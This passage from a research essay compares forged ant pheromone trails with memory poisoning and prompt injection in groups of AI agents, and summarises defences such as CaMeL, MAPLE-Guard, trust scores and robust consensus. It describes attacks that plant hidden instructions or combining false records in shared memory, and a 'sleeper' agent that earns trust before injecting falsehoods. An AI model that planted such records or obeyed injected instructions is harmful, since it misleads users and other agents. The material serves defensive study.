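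The loss need not be severe in ordinary use. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark by Alqithami in which forgetting within a fixed memory budget reduced computing costs without making agents less capable. Forgetting after an attack seems harder to do well. In *MemSecBench* (2026), repairs removed the poison in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases, but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

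## Does separating channels protect the group?

Decay removes a false trace only after agents have had time to read it. Separating channels acts earlier, and a designer can do it in four ways.

| Separation by | Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Only some agents can read a trace | Eavesdropping, and the spread of a false trace beyond its audience | Forgery by anyone who can write where the victims read |
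| Writer | Only some agents can write, change or delete a trace | Forging, altering, deleting and flooding by everyone else | A permitted writer that an attacker captures or deceives |
| Meaning | Traces about food, danger and instructions stay distinct | A false trace of one kind acting as another, such as a stored fact acting as a command | False traces of the right kind |
| Physical medium | Signals travel by different means, such as scent, light or radio | Jamming, wiping or flooding that affects only one medium | An attacker who can reach every medium in use |

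Limiting who can write to a channel protects its integrity, which is mainly what poisoning damages. Limiting who can read it protects confidentiality, but a completely private channel can still carry false traces.

### Trails that other species cannot read

Hangartner (1967), in *Spezifität und Inaktivierung des Spurpheromons von Lasius fuliginosus Latr.*, found this combination in an ant. None of the other species tested could follow the trail substance of *Lasius fuliginosus*, but its workers could follow that of every species tested from their subfamily except one. The ant's trails are hidden from its neighbours, but a false trail made with a neighbour's scent would probably mislead its workers. Every colony of the species has the same trail substance, so a rival colony could follow and forge its trails.

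Other ants also tolerate foreign scents. In *Ants Sense, and Follow, Trail Pheromones of Ant Community Members*, Chalissery, Renyard and colleagues (2019) drew synthetic trails on filter paper and measured how far single ants followed them. Black garden ants followed plain solvent for an average of 32 centimetres, their own species' scent for 199, and a blend of six species' scents, including their own, for 496. Western carpenter ants followed the blend and their own scent about equally far.

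The foreign scents did not spoil a trail, and they improved it for black garden ants. Chalissery and colleagues did not test the foreign scents without the ants' own scent, so the experiment does not show whether these ants would follow a wholly foreign trail. However, *The Trail Pheromone of the Venomous Samsum Ant, Pachycondyla sennaarensis* (Mashaly, Ahmed and colleagues, 2011) reports that samsum ants and *Tapinoma simrothi* respond to each other's trails. Chalissery and colleagues suggest that pest control could use one mixed scent to lead several species to poisoned bait.

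Species can also use the same chemical. *Trail pheromones and Dufour gland contents in three Camponotus species* (Kohl, Hölldobler and Bestmann, 2003) and *Species-specificity in trail pheromones and Dufour's gland contents of Camponotus atriceps* (Haak, Hölldobler and colleagues, 1996) together identified the main trail compounds of five carpenter ant species. The five species used only three compounds, one of which is also the black garden ant's main trail compound.

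### The "no entry" signal

Pharaoh's ants use different trail signals for different meanings. Robinson, Jackson and colleagues discovered in *Insect communication* (2005) that the ants' repellent pheromone works as a "no entry" sign. According to *The Bayesian superorganism*, the ants concentrate it at forks, where it can still influence a nestmate's choice.

*An agent-based model to investigate the roles of attractive and repellent pheromones* (Robinson, Ratnieks and Holcombe, 2008) simulated a fork with food on one branch, because removing one pheromone from a living colony would be very hard. Ants that found food laid attractive pheromone, and ants that reached the dead end laid repellent. Each ant usually took the branch with the higher total after subtracting repellent from attractive pheromone. In some runs, the researchers moved the food to the other branch halfway through.

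| Signals in use | Ants returning with food, food stays put | Ants returning with food, food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 88% | No significant change |
| Repellent only | 86% | 85% |
| Attractive only | 81% | 49% |
| Neither | 49% | Not tested |

Ants carrying food sometimes took a wrong turn on the way home and left attractive marks on the empty branch. Without the repellent, these marks built up in about 5% of runs until the colony got stuck on the branch with no food. When the food moved, a colony without the repellent never switched branches. Its 49% comes mostly from the first half of the run, because afterwards only ants that took a wrong turn found food.

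The model included no forged trails. Ants would presumably mark a false food trail that led to nothing with repellent in the same way, much as the cautionary pheromone helped simulated robots out of a false ring. But the ants add the two signals before they choose a path, so an attacker who could forge the repellent could turn ants away from a good trail. Robinson and colleagues fixed the repellent at 26 units per deposit when they varied the attractant's strength, and fixed the attractant at 2 when they varied the repellent's. At those fixed strengths, one forged "no entry" mark would cancel thirteen genuine food marks.

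### Defences or side effects

None of these experiments shows that species-specific trails or the repellent evolved to resist forgery. If false trails had been a serious danger to *Lasius fuliginosus*, its workers would probably ignore foreign scents, but they follow most of them. Its private trail would be more useful for hiding food from competitors than for preventing forgery, although Hangartner did not test that either.

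*Trail pheromone identification in the ant Crematogaster scutellaris* points out that the signals of species living in different places can drift apart without selection for it, or stay similar because nothing selects against the overlap. If a colony has no closely related competitors nearby, keeping its signals private from neighbouring colonies of its own species may matter more than separating them from those of other species.

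Ordinary foraging is enough to explain the repellent. Nigel Franks and collaborators modelled a hypothetical repellent in the 1990s and found that it made foraging far more efficient, though *Unway Sign* in Science News reports that other scientists' reviews of the model were "scathing". Repellent marks also do not have to be signals. Buckham-Bonnett (2013), in *Is the well-trodden path always the correct path?*, found that black garden ants following a trail avoided branches that unfed nestmates had walked on, apparently because of hydrocarbons that the ants' feet leave passively. If the repellent does protect against false trails, that protection is most likely a by-product.

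### Namespaces and write permissions

A designer of AI agents can separate their channels, for example by giving each agent a namespace, a section of the store with its own set of names, so that two agents can both save a "result" without overwriting each other. If each agent can read only its own namespace, neither poison nor useful notes in it reach the other agents. In the Tampere University experiment, giving agents private stores ended their cooperation completely.

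Single-writer entries, which only one agent can change but others can read, keep more of the benefit of sharing. With them, partners in the Tampere tasks could still have read each other's half of the calculation, but neither could have overwritten the other's "eighth_term".

A read-only store is stricter still, because agents can consult it, like a manual that people maintain, but cannot change it. A deceived agent therefore cannot poison the store, but an agent that finds an error also cannot correct it or use the store to warn others.

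Real systems can mix these rules. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes memories that grant access by role or individual field, and others that show each agent only the part of the shared store its role requires. *ClawMMU* (2026) argues that a layer beneath the applications should enforce such limits, as operating systems do for computer memory. The open problems it lists include where to place authority when several agents work together, and what to do about actions an agent took before losing permission.

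Write permissions fail when an attacker deceives a permitted writer. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes one such attack, eTAMP, which needs only a manipulated web page.

### Keeping untrusted data out of decisions

CaMeL, a defence presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), limits what hostile text can do once an agent reads it. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text and returns its answers to the program as variables, which the planning model can pass along without seeing their contents.

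Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to Anna. The program reads the notes, summarises them and sends the email. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward invoices to a stranger, the quarantined model might follow it, but the model can only return text to be used as the summary, so it cannot add a second email. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, so a policy can block sending anything to an address taken from an untrusted source.

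A wrong figure in the notes can still end up in the summary, because CaMeL controls which actions untrusted data can cause but does not check whether the data are true. Multi-CaMeL extends the idea to groups. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so that one agent's data do not enter the next planner's instructions.

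Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on office-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Combining 21 tasks with five attacks gave 105 cases. Both systems resisted every attack with all four models tested, even with their data-flow policies switched off, so these attacks were too weak to show what the policies add.

The loss in task completion was clearer. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, and with them off, about 15% more. CaMeL's planner must fix its plan before it reads anything, which makes it hard to carry out a request such as "do what the latest message asks". ELBA lets an agent alternate between reading and acting, but lowers the agent's privileges once it has read untrusted data.

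To make the test harder, Zhou and colleagues modified ELBA so that any part that read an injected instruction carried it out. Without policies, up to 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of 2,940 succeeded, but the agents completed only 44% of their tasks, compared with 73% without policies.

This kind of separation is harder to apply to memory because retrieved records also act as instructions. *SMSR* argues that access controls relying on distinguishing records from instructions therefore do not work there. Preventing a planner from seeing its memories would protect it from them, but it would also prevent the planner from learning from them.

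### Links that no message graph shows

Some defences for groups of agents monitor who sends messages to whom and cut suspicious connections. Xiong and colleagues argue that these defences miss memory links, which form when agents write, share, retrieve or reuse a stored note. A note that moves from private to shared memory can later reach an agent that has never exchanged a message with the attacker, even several rounds on. A map of messages shows no path between the two, and cutting off the attacker's messages at that point would not stop the note.

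The MAPLE-Guard defence checks notes at four gates. The first acts when an agent writes a note, and can reject it, quarantine it or attach a warning that it is unverified. Another filters notes before they enter an agent's prompt. A promotion gate controls whether a private note may become shared, and a cross-agent gate checks that the note is still active and that the recipient is allowed to see it.

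Except at the cross-agent gate, the guard uses a risk score made up of eight signals, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The signals include where the note came from, how it has moved between agents, whether its text describes it as "validated" or "successful", and whether it pushes a particular answer. Fixed rules and word patterns calculate them, without another language model. A score of 0.34 blocks promotion to shared memory, and a score of 0.48 blocks retrieval. Origin and movement together have a weight of 0.44, so on those two signals alone, a harmless-looking note with the worst possible history would score high enough to be kept out of shared memory but not high enough to stop its own agent from reading it. Separate rules on trust and hazard can still block such a note.

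The table shows results under attack for Xiong and colleagues' groups of eight agents. A "poisoned failure" is a wrong final answer from an honest agent that had retrieved poison. Each cell gives the rate without the guard, then with it.

| Test | Qwen3.5: tasks solved | Qwen3.5: poisoned failures | Gemma 4: tasks solved | Gemma 4: poisoned failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam | 47% → 90% | 51% → 0.3% | 22% → 56% | 75% → 6% |
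| Long conversation histories | 54% → 74% | 38% → 0.9% | 38% → 42% | 68% → 0.7% |
| Everyday apps | 43% → 99.8% | 35% → 0.2% | 24% → 95% | 69% → 0% |
| Common-sense questions | 68% → 80% | 38% → 24% | 75% → 79% | 29% → 22% |
| Attacks through tools | 80% → 98% | 21% → 5% | 15% → 33% | 84% → 56% |

The guard did best in the top three rows, where the attacks targeted memory directly. Message-based defences were unreliable against these attacks because their effect depended on the model. On the exam with Gemma 4, six such defences left the rate of poisoned failures at 74% to 88%, no real improvement on having no defence. With Qwen3.5, they cut the rate from 51% to between 6% and 11%.

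Checking notes only when agents retrieve them was also much weaker. In a separate test with Gemma 4 on the everyday apps, using all four gates gave 88% success and almost no poisoned failures, while using the retrieval gate alone gave 65% success and 22% poisoned failures. On the conversation histories, removing the promotion gate did more damage than removing any other gate, raising poisoned failures from 0.9% to 14.5%. This makes sense because promotion spreads one agent's problem to the whole group.

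When there was no attack, the guard lowered the success rate in only three of ten comparisons, by at most 1.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 7 points. The gains may come from the guard ignoring memories that have little to do with the question.

Other results are less encouraging. Under tool attacks, agents using Gemma 4 solved 61% of tasks with PIGuard, a detector that looks for injected instructions in retrieved notes, but only 33% with MAPLE-Guard. MAPLE-Guard reduced poisoned failures only from 26.5% to 23.2% in groups of 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% in groups of 50. The full version also received feedback after each task on whether the group's answer was correct, based on the benchmark's solution. Without this feedback, success on the everyday apps fell from 88% to 68%, and deployed systems often have no answer key to provide it. Xiong and colleagues also assumed that attackers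 did not know about the guard and could not falsify the records of where notes came from.

### What barriers cost

A barrier has to act before anyone knows whether a trace is true. It therefore goes by the writer, the kind of trace or the route, and blocks true traces that share those features. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the traces passing through a link are poisoned, each doing harm $H$, and the rest each bring a benefit $V$. Closing the link is worthwhile only if

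$$fH > (1-f)V.$$

If 1% of traces are poisoned, blocking traces indiscriminately is worthwhile only if each poisoned trace does more than 99 times as much harm as an honest trace does good. A note that redirects payments might do that much harm, but a bad tip about formatting would not. A guard that can tell some poisoned notes from honest ones is justified at a lower level of harm because it blocks fewer honest notes for each poisoned one. This is probably why MAPLE-Guard had so little downside when there was no attack.

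Restrictions can also spread, because in many systems an agent that reads restricted information becomes restricted itself, as does everything it writes afterwards. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" with sensitive information in groups of agents that passed results to one another. They measured the share of tool calls that became restricted, a rough guide to how much useful work the rules might block.

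Routing everything through a central coordinator made the problem worse, because the coordinator picked up restrictions and passed them on. With five working agents and a task of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, about five percentage points more calls ended up restricted than with direct links. Direct links between all agents avoided the extra loss, but a group of 5 has 10 links to monitor and a group of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to lift restrictions.

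*APPA* (2026) describes a way to keep untrusted data separate from an agent's main task. The agent reads the data in a temporary branch, and only a result in a fixed format returns to the main task, which stays unrestricted. In 1,320 guarded test runs, no attack succeeded, and the system kept between 64% and 91% of its usefulness. A fixed format can exclude hidden commands, but it can't exclude a false number that fits the format.

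### Requiring two channels to agree

An agent could also act only when two separate channels support the same conclusion. Ants do something similar when they combine a trail with their own memory, which an attacker who forges trails cannot alter. *Combining social and private information*, a review of ant navigation, notes that a pheromone trail does not by itself show which direction leads to food, so ants use private cues to choose the direction.

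Suppose a group acts only when two channels both signal, and each channel carries a false signal 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are false together only $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of the time, or once in 10,000. But if each channel picks up a real food source 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time, so the group misses nearly a fifth of its opportunities.

Now suppose that one attacker falsifies both channels at once with probability $c$, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability $x$. The chance that both are false is

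$$c + (1-c)x^2.$$

If $c$ and $x$ are both 0.5%, each channel is still wrong about 1% of the time, so testing them separately would reveal nothing unusual. But both are now wrong at the same time about 0.5% of the time, fifty times as often as before. If the attacker causes every error and always controls both channels, both are wrong together 1% of the time, and the second channel adds no protection.

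Channels that look separate may have a common source. An AI agent might check a note in shared memory against a web search, but if another agent copied the note from a planted web page that the search also finds, the two will agree. Using different physical media doesn't guarantee independence either. The parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi* resembles its host's queens in both scent and vibration, so a worker that required both signals to agree could still accept the parasite.

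## How can agents decide which signals to trust?

An agent can decide how much to trust a signal by asking who wrote it, whether that writer has been reliable, and whether the content agrees with other evidence. Agreement between two channels is convincing only if no single attacker controls both, so the agent has to consider where its signals came from.

Suppose an AI agent finds a note in shared memory that gives a supplier's new bank account. The log shows that the purchasing agent wrote it, and that agent has been accurate for months. But the supplier's latest invoice still shows the old account. The purchasing agent may have copied the new number from a forged email, in which case the note is false even though the log is correct and the agent has a good record.

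### What a signature proves

With a digital signature, agents can answer only the first question. The writer combines the text with a secret key to produce a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. As with the signatures proposed for AntNet, a valid signature does not make the text true. For example, a deceived purchasing agent can sign a false account number. An attacker can also steal a key and sign as its owner, or create ten keys and sign as ten writers.

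Good provenance therefore includes more than a name. The Agentic AI Foundation's August 2026 blog post *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* recommends recording who wrote a piece of context and when, and tying it to the files that existed at the time, so that a system can detect outdated notes. It also recommends judging a note by its intended use. For example, a memory good enough to help write an explanation may not be good enough to authorise a change to a live system.

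### Averages that tolerate a few liars

A group can also compare reports without knowing anything about their sources. Suppose five sensors report temperatures of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100 degrees, and the last report is false. The mean is 28, far from the other four readings. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 10. If the false report were a million degrees instead, the mean would rise to 200,008 but the median would still be 10.

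A minority of liars can still shift the median a little. If three false readings of 100 are added to the four honest ones, the median becomes 11, the highest honest value. It cannot go higher than that while honest readings outnumber false ones.

If the original attacker adds five forged identities that also report 100, six of the ten readings are false and the median becomes 100. Four would have been enough. Such a Sybil attack defeats any rule that counts writers. Signatures do not prevent it, because each forged identity can have its own valid key. A defender has to limit identities, for example by keeping a closed list of members, charging for each identity, or asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the proposed Wi-Fi meetings between Waze users.

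The median also requires separate readings, so it would not work for ant pheromone, which merges into one total.

### Discarding extreme neighbours

In many groups, nobody collects all the readings. Each agent holds a value, hears its neighbours' values, and repeatedly replaces its own with a weighted average. This usually brings the group to agreement, but a single agent that never changes its value can draw all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple remedy called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. It assumes that each agent has at most $F$ lying neighbours. At every step, an honest agent does the following:

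1. It sorts its neighbours' values.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the $F$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the $F$ smallest values below its own.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

In symbols, agent $i$ moves to

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in K_i[t]} w_{ij}[t]\,x_j[t],$$

where $K_i[t]$ contains the agent itself and the neighbours it kept, and the weights are positive and add up to 1.

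Suppose an agent holds 10 and its neighbours hold 9, 10, 11 and 100. With $F=1$ and equal weights, it discards 100 and 9, even though the 9 came from an honest neighbour, and moves to $(10+10+11)/3$, or about 10.3.

As long as the limit of $F$ liars holds, honest agents stay within the range of the honest agents' starting values. If a false value higher than every honest one survived the discarding, the agent must have discarded $F$ other values at least as high. Those would also be false, so the agent would have $F+1$ lying neighbours, which exceeds the limit. An attacker can exceed the limit by forging identities. If this adds five more neighbours reporting 100, the agent in the example still discards only one report of 100 and moves to about 66.

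Staying in range does not guarantee agreement, which also depends on the shape of the network. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, with each agent connected to everyone in its own group and to exactly two agents in the other. The groups start at different values, and all eight agents use $F=2$. Each agent ignores its two outside neighbours as extreme, just as it would ignore liars, so neither group ever moves even though all eight agents are honest.

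To rule out such deadlocks, LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a property called robustness. Pick any two groups of agents with no members in common, and call an agent well informed if it has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside its own group. The network is $(F+1,F+1)$-robust if, for every such pair, at least one of these conditions holds:

- Every agent in the first group is well informed.
- Every agent in the second group is well informed.
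- The two groups together contain at least $F+1$ well-informed agents.

In a fixed network with at most $F$ liars in total, W-MSR always brings the honest agents to agreement if and only if the network has this property. The proof assumes that a liar sends the same value to all its neighbours. This assumption suits a shared medium fairly well, since a public trace normally looks the same to every reader.

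A Byzantine agent that tells different neighbours different things is harder to resist. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a sufficient condition for resisting up to $F$ such agents: in any two separate groups, at least one agent has $2F+1$ neighbours outside its own group. The same condition is sufficient for more than $F$ liars in total if each liar tells all its neighbours the same thing and no agent has more than $F$ liars as neighbours.

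These conditions require many links. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that the theory does not guarantee that W-MSR will reach agreement in a network where each agent has only three neighbours, and that no resilient method can guarantee the true average of the honest values. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that a sparser network can suffice if agents relay values over several links. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) formalises W-MSR in Coq, a program for checking proofs. The mathematics is therefore well supported, and problems in practice are more likely to come from the choice of $F$, which someone has to guess in advance.

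### Robots that pay a deposit

W-MSR has no memory, so a liar can try again at every step without penalty. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, made false reports expensive instead. Their robots shared a blockchain, a ledger that every robot copies and that grows only when a majority accepts the new entries. A smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger, managed the payments.

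Up to 24 small robots drove at random over a 1.9-metre-square floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. In the main tests, the lying robots always reported 0%, as a robot with a loose sensor might.

Each report required a deposit of 40 tokens. Once the contract had as many reports as there were robots, it averaged them to get a first estimate. In later rounds, it discarded reports more than 20 percentage points from the current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose reports it accepted got their deposits back, plus an equal share of the deposits the others lost. If it rejected three of 16 reports, for example, the 13 robots with accepted reports would each gain about 9.2 tokens.

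The contract also paid every robot a basic income of 20 tokens, but at increasingly long intervals (at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in the ledger). All robots could therefore afford to report at first, but later only those whose reports were accepted could afford to report regularly.

Without liars, the physical robots' median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine liars among the 24, it stayed below 2.2 points, though the swarm took longer to settle. By comparison, a plain average would be off by 9.4 points (15.6% instead of 25%) if all nine liars reported 0% and the honest robots measured perfectly. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them liars, the median error stayed below 3 points.

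These results depend on what the liars report. The table shows calculated rather than experimental results from applying the published rule to a swarm of 24 robots in which every honest robot reports exactly 25%.

| Liars | Their report | First average | What the contract would do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 34.4% | Accept the honest reports and reject the false ones |
| 6 | 0% | 18.8% | Accept all reports |
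| 6 | 10% | 21.3% | Accept all reports |
| 7 | 100% | 46.9% | Reject all reports |

The second row matches one of the conditions in the experiments, where the liars did lose their influence. Honest readings vary, so chance may have raised the estimate above 20%, making a report of 0% too extreme. Such variation would not expose the liars in the third row, because 10% is within 20 points of the true value. In the last row, a minority of liars shifts the average so far that honest robots lose their deposits too. Strobel and colleagues tested liars that reported random values or switched at random between 0% and 100%, but not a group that always reported 100%.

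Strobel and colleagues recognise that a liar could stay just inside the accepted range, or build up tokens through honest reports before it begins to lie. They expect the damage to be limited because most robots are honest. They also suggest that robots first commit to their reports in encrypted form, so that a liar cannot adjust its own report to match the others. This would not stop a liar that measures the floor itself, because it would already know roughly what the others will report.

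Honest robots sometimes lost deposits too. In one long simulated run, two of them made poor early estimates because they had seen only a few tiles. The contract rejected these reports, and both robots later received far fewer tokens than the other honest robots. A robot with fewer tokens cannot report as often, so an unlucky start can limit reports from a good sensor for a long time.

The scheme also needs an honest majority of robots and a fixed list of members. If an attacker controls more than half of the robots, nobody can rely on the ledger. In an open swarm, an attacker could register the same robot several times, and each identity would receive the basic income. Strobel and colleagues suggest that existing members could vote on newcomers or vouch for them, or that the robots' owners could grant permission. Even in a closed swarm, dishonest robots might be the majority in a group that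 lost contact with the rest.

### Paying for good directions

*A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to foraging. In the simulation, 25 robots carried items from a food site to a nest. Each robot kept track of both places by measuring its own movements. Errors built up over time, and the robot corrected them using directions from others that had visited more recently. When one robot gave out directions that were wrong by 90 degrees, the honest robots collected half as many items.

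The first defence was scepticism. A robot used new directions only if they resembled its own or a second robot confirmed them. Under attack, sceptical robots collected almost twice as much as trusting ones. When no robot gave false directions, they collected less, because sceptical robots with poor motion sensors got lost while waiting for confirmation.

The second defence was a market in which robots sold directions to each other. When a robot delivered an item, it kept half the reward, and the robots that had given it directions shared the other half. Directions earned more if they were within 30 degrees of many others. Later, each seller also had to stake tokens, and lost some of them if its directions were unusual.

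Adding the market to scepticism made no noticeable difference with one liar, but with three, robots that had both defences collected significantly more than those that were only sceptical. Liars whose directions were wrong by less than 30 degrees escaped the penalty and did slight damage. They kept earning money by carrying food, so even with stakes their wealth grew slowly instead of running out.

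Van Calck and colleagues propose that robots could one day use wealth as a sign of reliability. However, among honest robots, those with worse motion sensors also ended up poorer. Low wealth would therefore identify robots that give bad directions, but it wouldn't show whether they do so deliberately. The difference hardly matters to a robot that needs directions, though it would matter to an owner deciding whether to repair a robot or ban it.

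### An agent that earns trust before it lies

AI agents that share a memory can build up a reputation in the same way. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that runs on the user's own computer and serves several agents. The system keeps a trust score for each agent and blocks an agent from writing or deleting if that score falls below 0.3. For every entry, it also records which agent wrote it, how that agent connected, the agent's trust score at the time, and every later change.

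The tests use a Bayesian score, which means that each new piece of evidence updates an earlier estimate. The system keeps a total $\alpha$ for good behaviour and a total $\beta$ for bad, and calculates

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

A new agent starts with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, so its trust score is 0.67. Entries that fit what the store already contains raise the score, and contradictory entries lower it.

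Bhardwaj simulated agents that each performed 200 operations. Honest agents ended with a trust score of about 0.95, and an agent that injected false entries from the start ended at 0.05. A "sleeper" agent behaved normally for 100 operations, then injected contradictory entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, which is low enough for the system to block it.

The final score does not show how many false entries the sleeper could write before losing trust. A trust of 0.902 with $\beta$ still at 1 implies that $\alpha$ had reached about 9.2. For trust to end at 0.249, $\beta$ must have grown to about 27.8, or by roughly 0.27 per false entry. Trust falls below 0.3 when $\beta$ exceeds about 21.5, which takes about 77 false entries. By the same calculation, it would take about 640 if the sleeper had behaved well for 1,000 operations instead of 100.

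These estimates assume that every operation of a kind counts equally. Bhardwaj also gives a formula in which agents start at 1.0 and each signal counts for less as an agent's history grows. If the penalty for a contradictory entry is the published 0.02 and trust cannot exceed 1, an agent with 100 good operations could write about 84 false entries, and one with 1,000 could write about 460. Under either formula, a patient attacker can do more damage before being blocked, and an attacker that needs only one false entry would never be blocked.

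The score depends on the system detecting false entries. One that contradicts nothing in the store may count as good behaviour. Trust also does not yet affect the order of search results, so a doubtful agent's entries rank as highly as any others until the system blocks that agent. An operator can then use the record of authors to find everything the agent wrote, which is probably a more dependable benefit than the score. No honest agents fell under suspicion in the trust tests, but the tests all used synthetic data, and real honest agents may make more mistakes than simulated ones.

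### Harmless records that combine

*MemPoison* shows why checking each entry separately is not enough. It contains 1,227 test cases in which an attacker plants false material in an agent's memory through ordinary channels, such as a user's message, a tool's output or a note from another agent.

In the simplest cases, the attacker plants one plainly false record. In others, the attacker plants several records that look harmless. For example, one may list two places where a company can deploy its software, another may describe the newer place as faster, and a third may give its address, which belongs to the attacker. The first two records could be true, and the harm appears only when an agent retrieves all three and combines them. In a third group of cases, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as when a month-end report is being prepared.

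The researchers tested ten language models. The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | One false record | Several that combine | Dormant until triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Weight records by source | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Compare new records with trusted ones | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Have a language model judge new records | 12% | 22% | 19% |
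| Source weights, comparison and a filter for unusual records | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Source weighting multiplied a record's relevance by 0.7 if it came from a user, 0.4 if it came from a tool and 0.3 if it came from another agent. The agent then read only the three highest-scoring records. The weighting did almost nothing to stop attacks that used a single record, probably because a record that closely matched the request still ranked in the top three. It worked much better against attacks that combined several records, because these fail if one essential record is missing.

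The comparison with trusted records had the opposite strength. It caught most single planted records, which contradict something the agent already knows, but missed more of those that contradict nothing until they are combined. When the researchers removed the whole set of planted records from the agent's context, 89% of the poisoned answers in the combination cases became correct. Dash and colleagues also found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

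These defences can also reject true records, because the comparison scores a genuine update the same way as an attack. It gives a record up to 0.45 for overlap with a trusted record, 0.35 if an address differs, and 0.20 for words such as "replace" or "switch", and it rejects any record with a total above 0.58. Suppose a colleague correctly reports that a server has moved. The new address and the word "switch" bring the note to 0.55, so even a slight overlap with the old record would get it rejected.

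The benchmark's main measure of ordinary performance stayed near 94% for most defences, but it does not capture this loss of harmless records because it used only the original background records, which the comparison lets in automatically. The researchers set adjustable thresholds so that a defence would reject about 15% of harmless records. They also tested the extreme case of rejecting every new record. This cut the attackers' success to 3.7%, but the agents then completed only 2.2% of the tasks that depended on a genuine update correctly.

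### Ants that trust their own memory

An ant can judge a trail only by comparing it with what it knows, mainly its memory of earlier trips, because it cannot tell who laid the trail or whether that ant has been reliable.

When an ant's memory of a route conflicts with a trail, species differ in which they follow. According to the review *Regulation of Ant Foraging*, black garden ants, the wood ant *Formica lugubris* and the bullet ant *Paraponera clavata* rely on memory. Argentine ants and two species of leafcutter, *Atta cephalotes* and *Atta laevigata*, follow the trail, and the Australian meat ant shows no clear preference. A false trail would therefore probably mislead experienced Argentine ants more easily than experienced black garden ants. Black garden ants depend more on trails in dim light, because their memory of a route is partly visual.

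Following a pheromone trail does not necessarily help ants learn a route. In *The Effect of Trail Pheromone and Path Confinement on Learning*, black garden ants made repeated trips through a maze with two forks. They made few mistakes while the pheromone was there, but their accuracy dropped when the researchers removed it on the seventh visit. Without it, they were no more accurate than ants that had learned the maze without pheromone. On difficult routes, even a species that usually favours memory may therefore have little memory of the route to check a trail against.

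Wenig, Bach and Czaczkes (2021), in *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility*, tested what black garden ants do when a trail keeps misleading them. The ants repeatedly visited a Y-shaped maze. One arm had a strong but realistic pheromone trail and led to an electric shock, bitter quinine or both. The other arm was unmarked and led to sugar water. The ants learned to ignore the trail but not to avoid it, although it reliably marked the wrong arm.

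A standard result from statistics makes the difference clear. Suppose several independent sources each point to one of two branches, and a source is right with probability $p$. The best way to combine them is to give each one the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one that is right half the time gets 0. A source that is right only 10% of the time gets about −2.2, so it is as useful as the first if the listener does the opposite of what it recommends. The ants seem able to reduce a trail's weight to zero but not to make it negative.

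*Combining social and private information* suggests that a basic limit on how ants process pheromones may prevent them from treating trails as a warning, since trails have usually led to something good. According to the review, ants that navigate alone more readily abandon cues that have become associated with punishment.

Stopping at zero may also be safer against a deliberate liar. If readers did the opposite of whatever a known liar recommended, the liar could mark the good branch to send them down the bad one. It cannot steer readers who ignore its signals.

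### False accusations and newcomers

If liars are rare, even a fairly accurate test for them can flag more honest agents than liars. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are liars, and a test flags 95% of liars and 5% of honest agents. It will flag nine or ten liars and about 50 honest agents, so about five in every six agents it flags are honest.

Waiting for a second flag helps if the errors are independent. The test would then flag about nine liars and two or three honest agents. But errors often have a lasting cause. A robot with a worn wheel will keep giving bad directions, and an agent that works on unusual tasks will keep writing unusual notes. Giving such an agent's signals less weight does less harm than excluding it, and leaves it a way to regain trust. Luna and Lu's foraging robots allowed for this kind of recovery, since a missing robot's late return removed the strikes its absence had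 caused.

An attacker could also try to get honest agents punished. If it plants a false claim on a web page and an honest agent copies the claim into shared memory, a reputation system that records only the last writer will penalise the honest agent. If the system also recorded the page as the source, it could lower its trust in the page instead.

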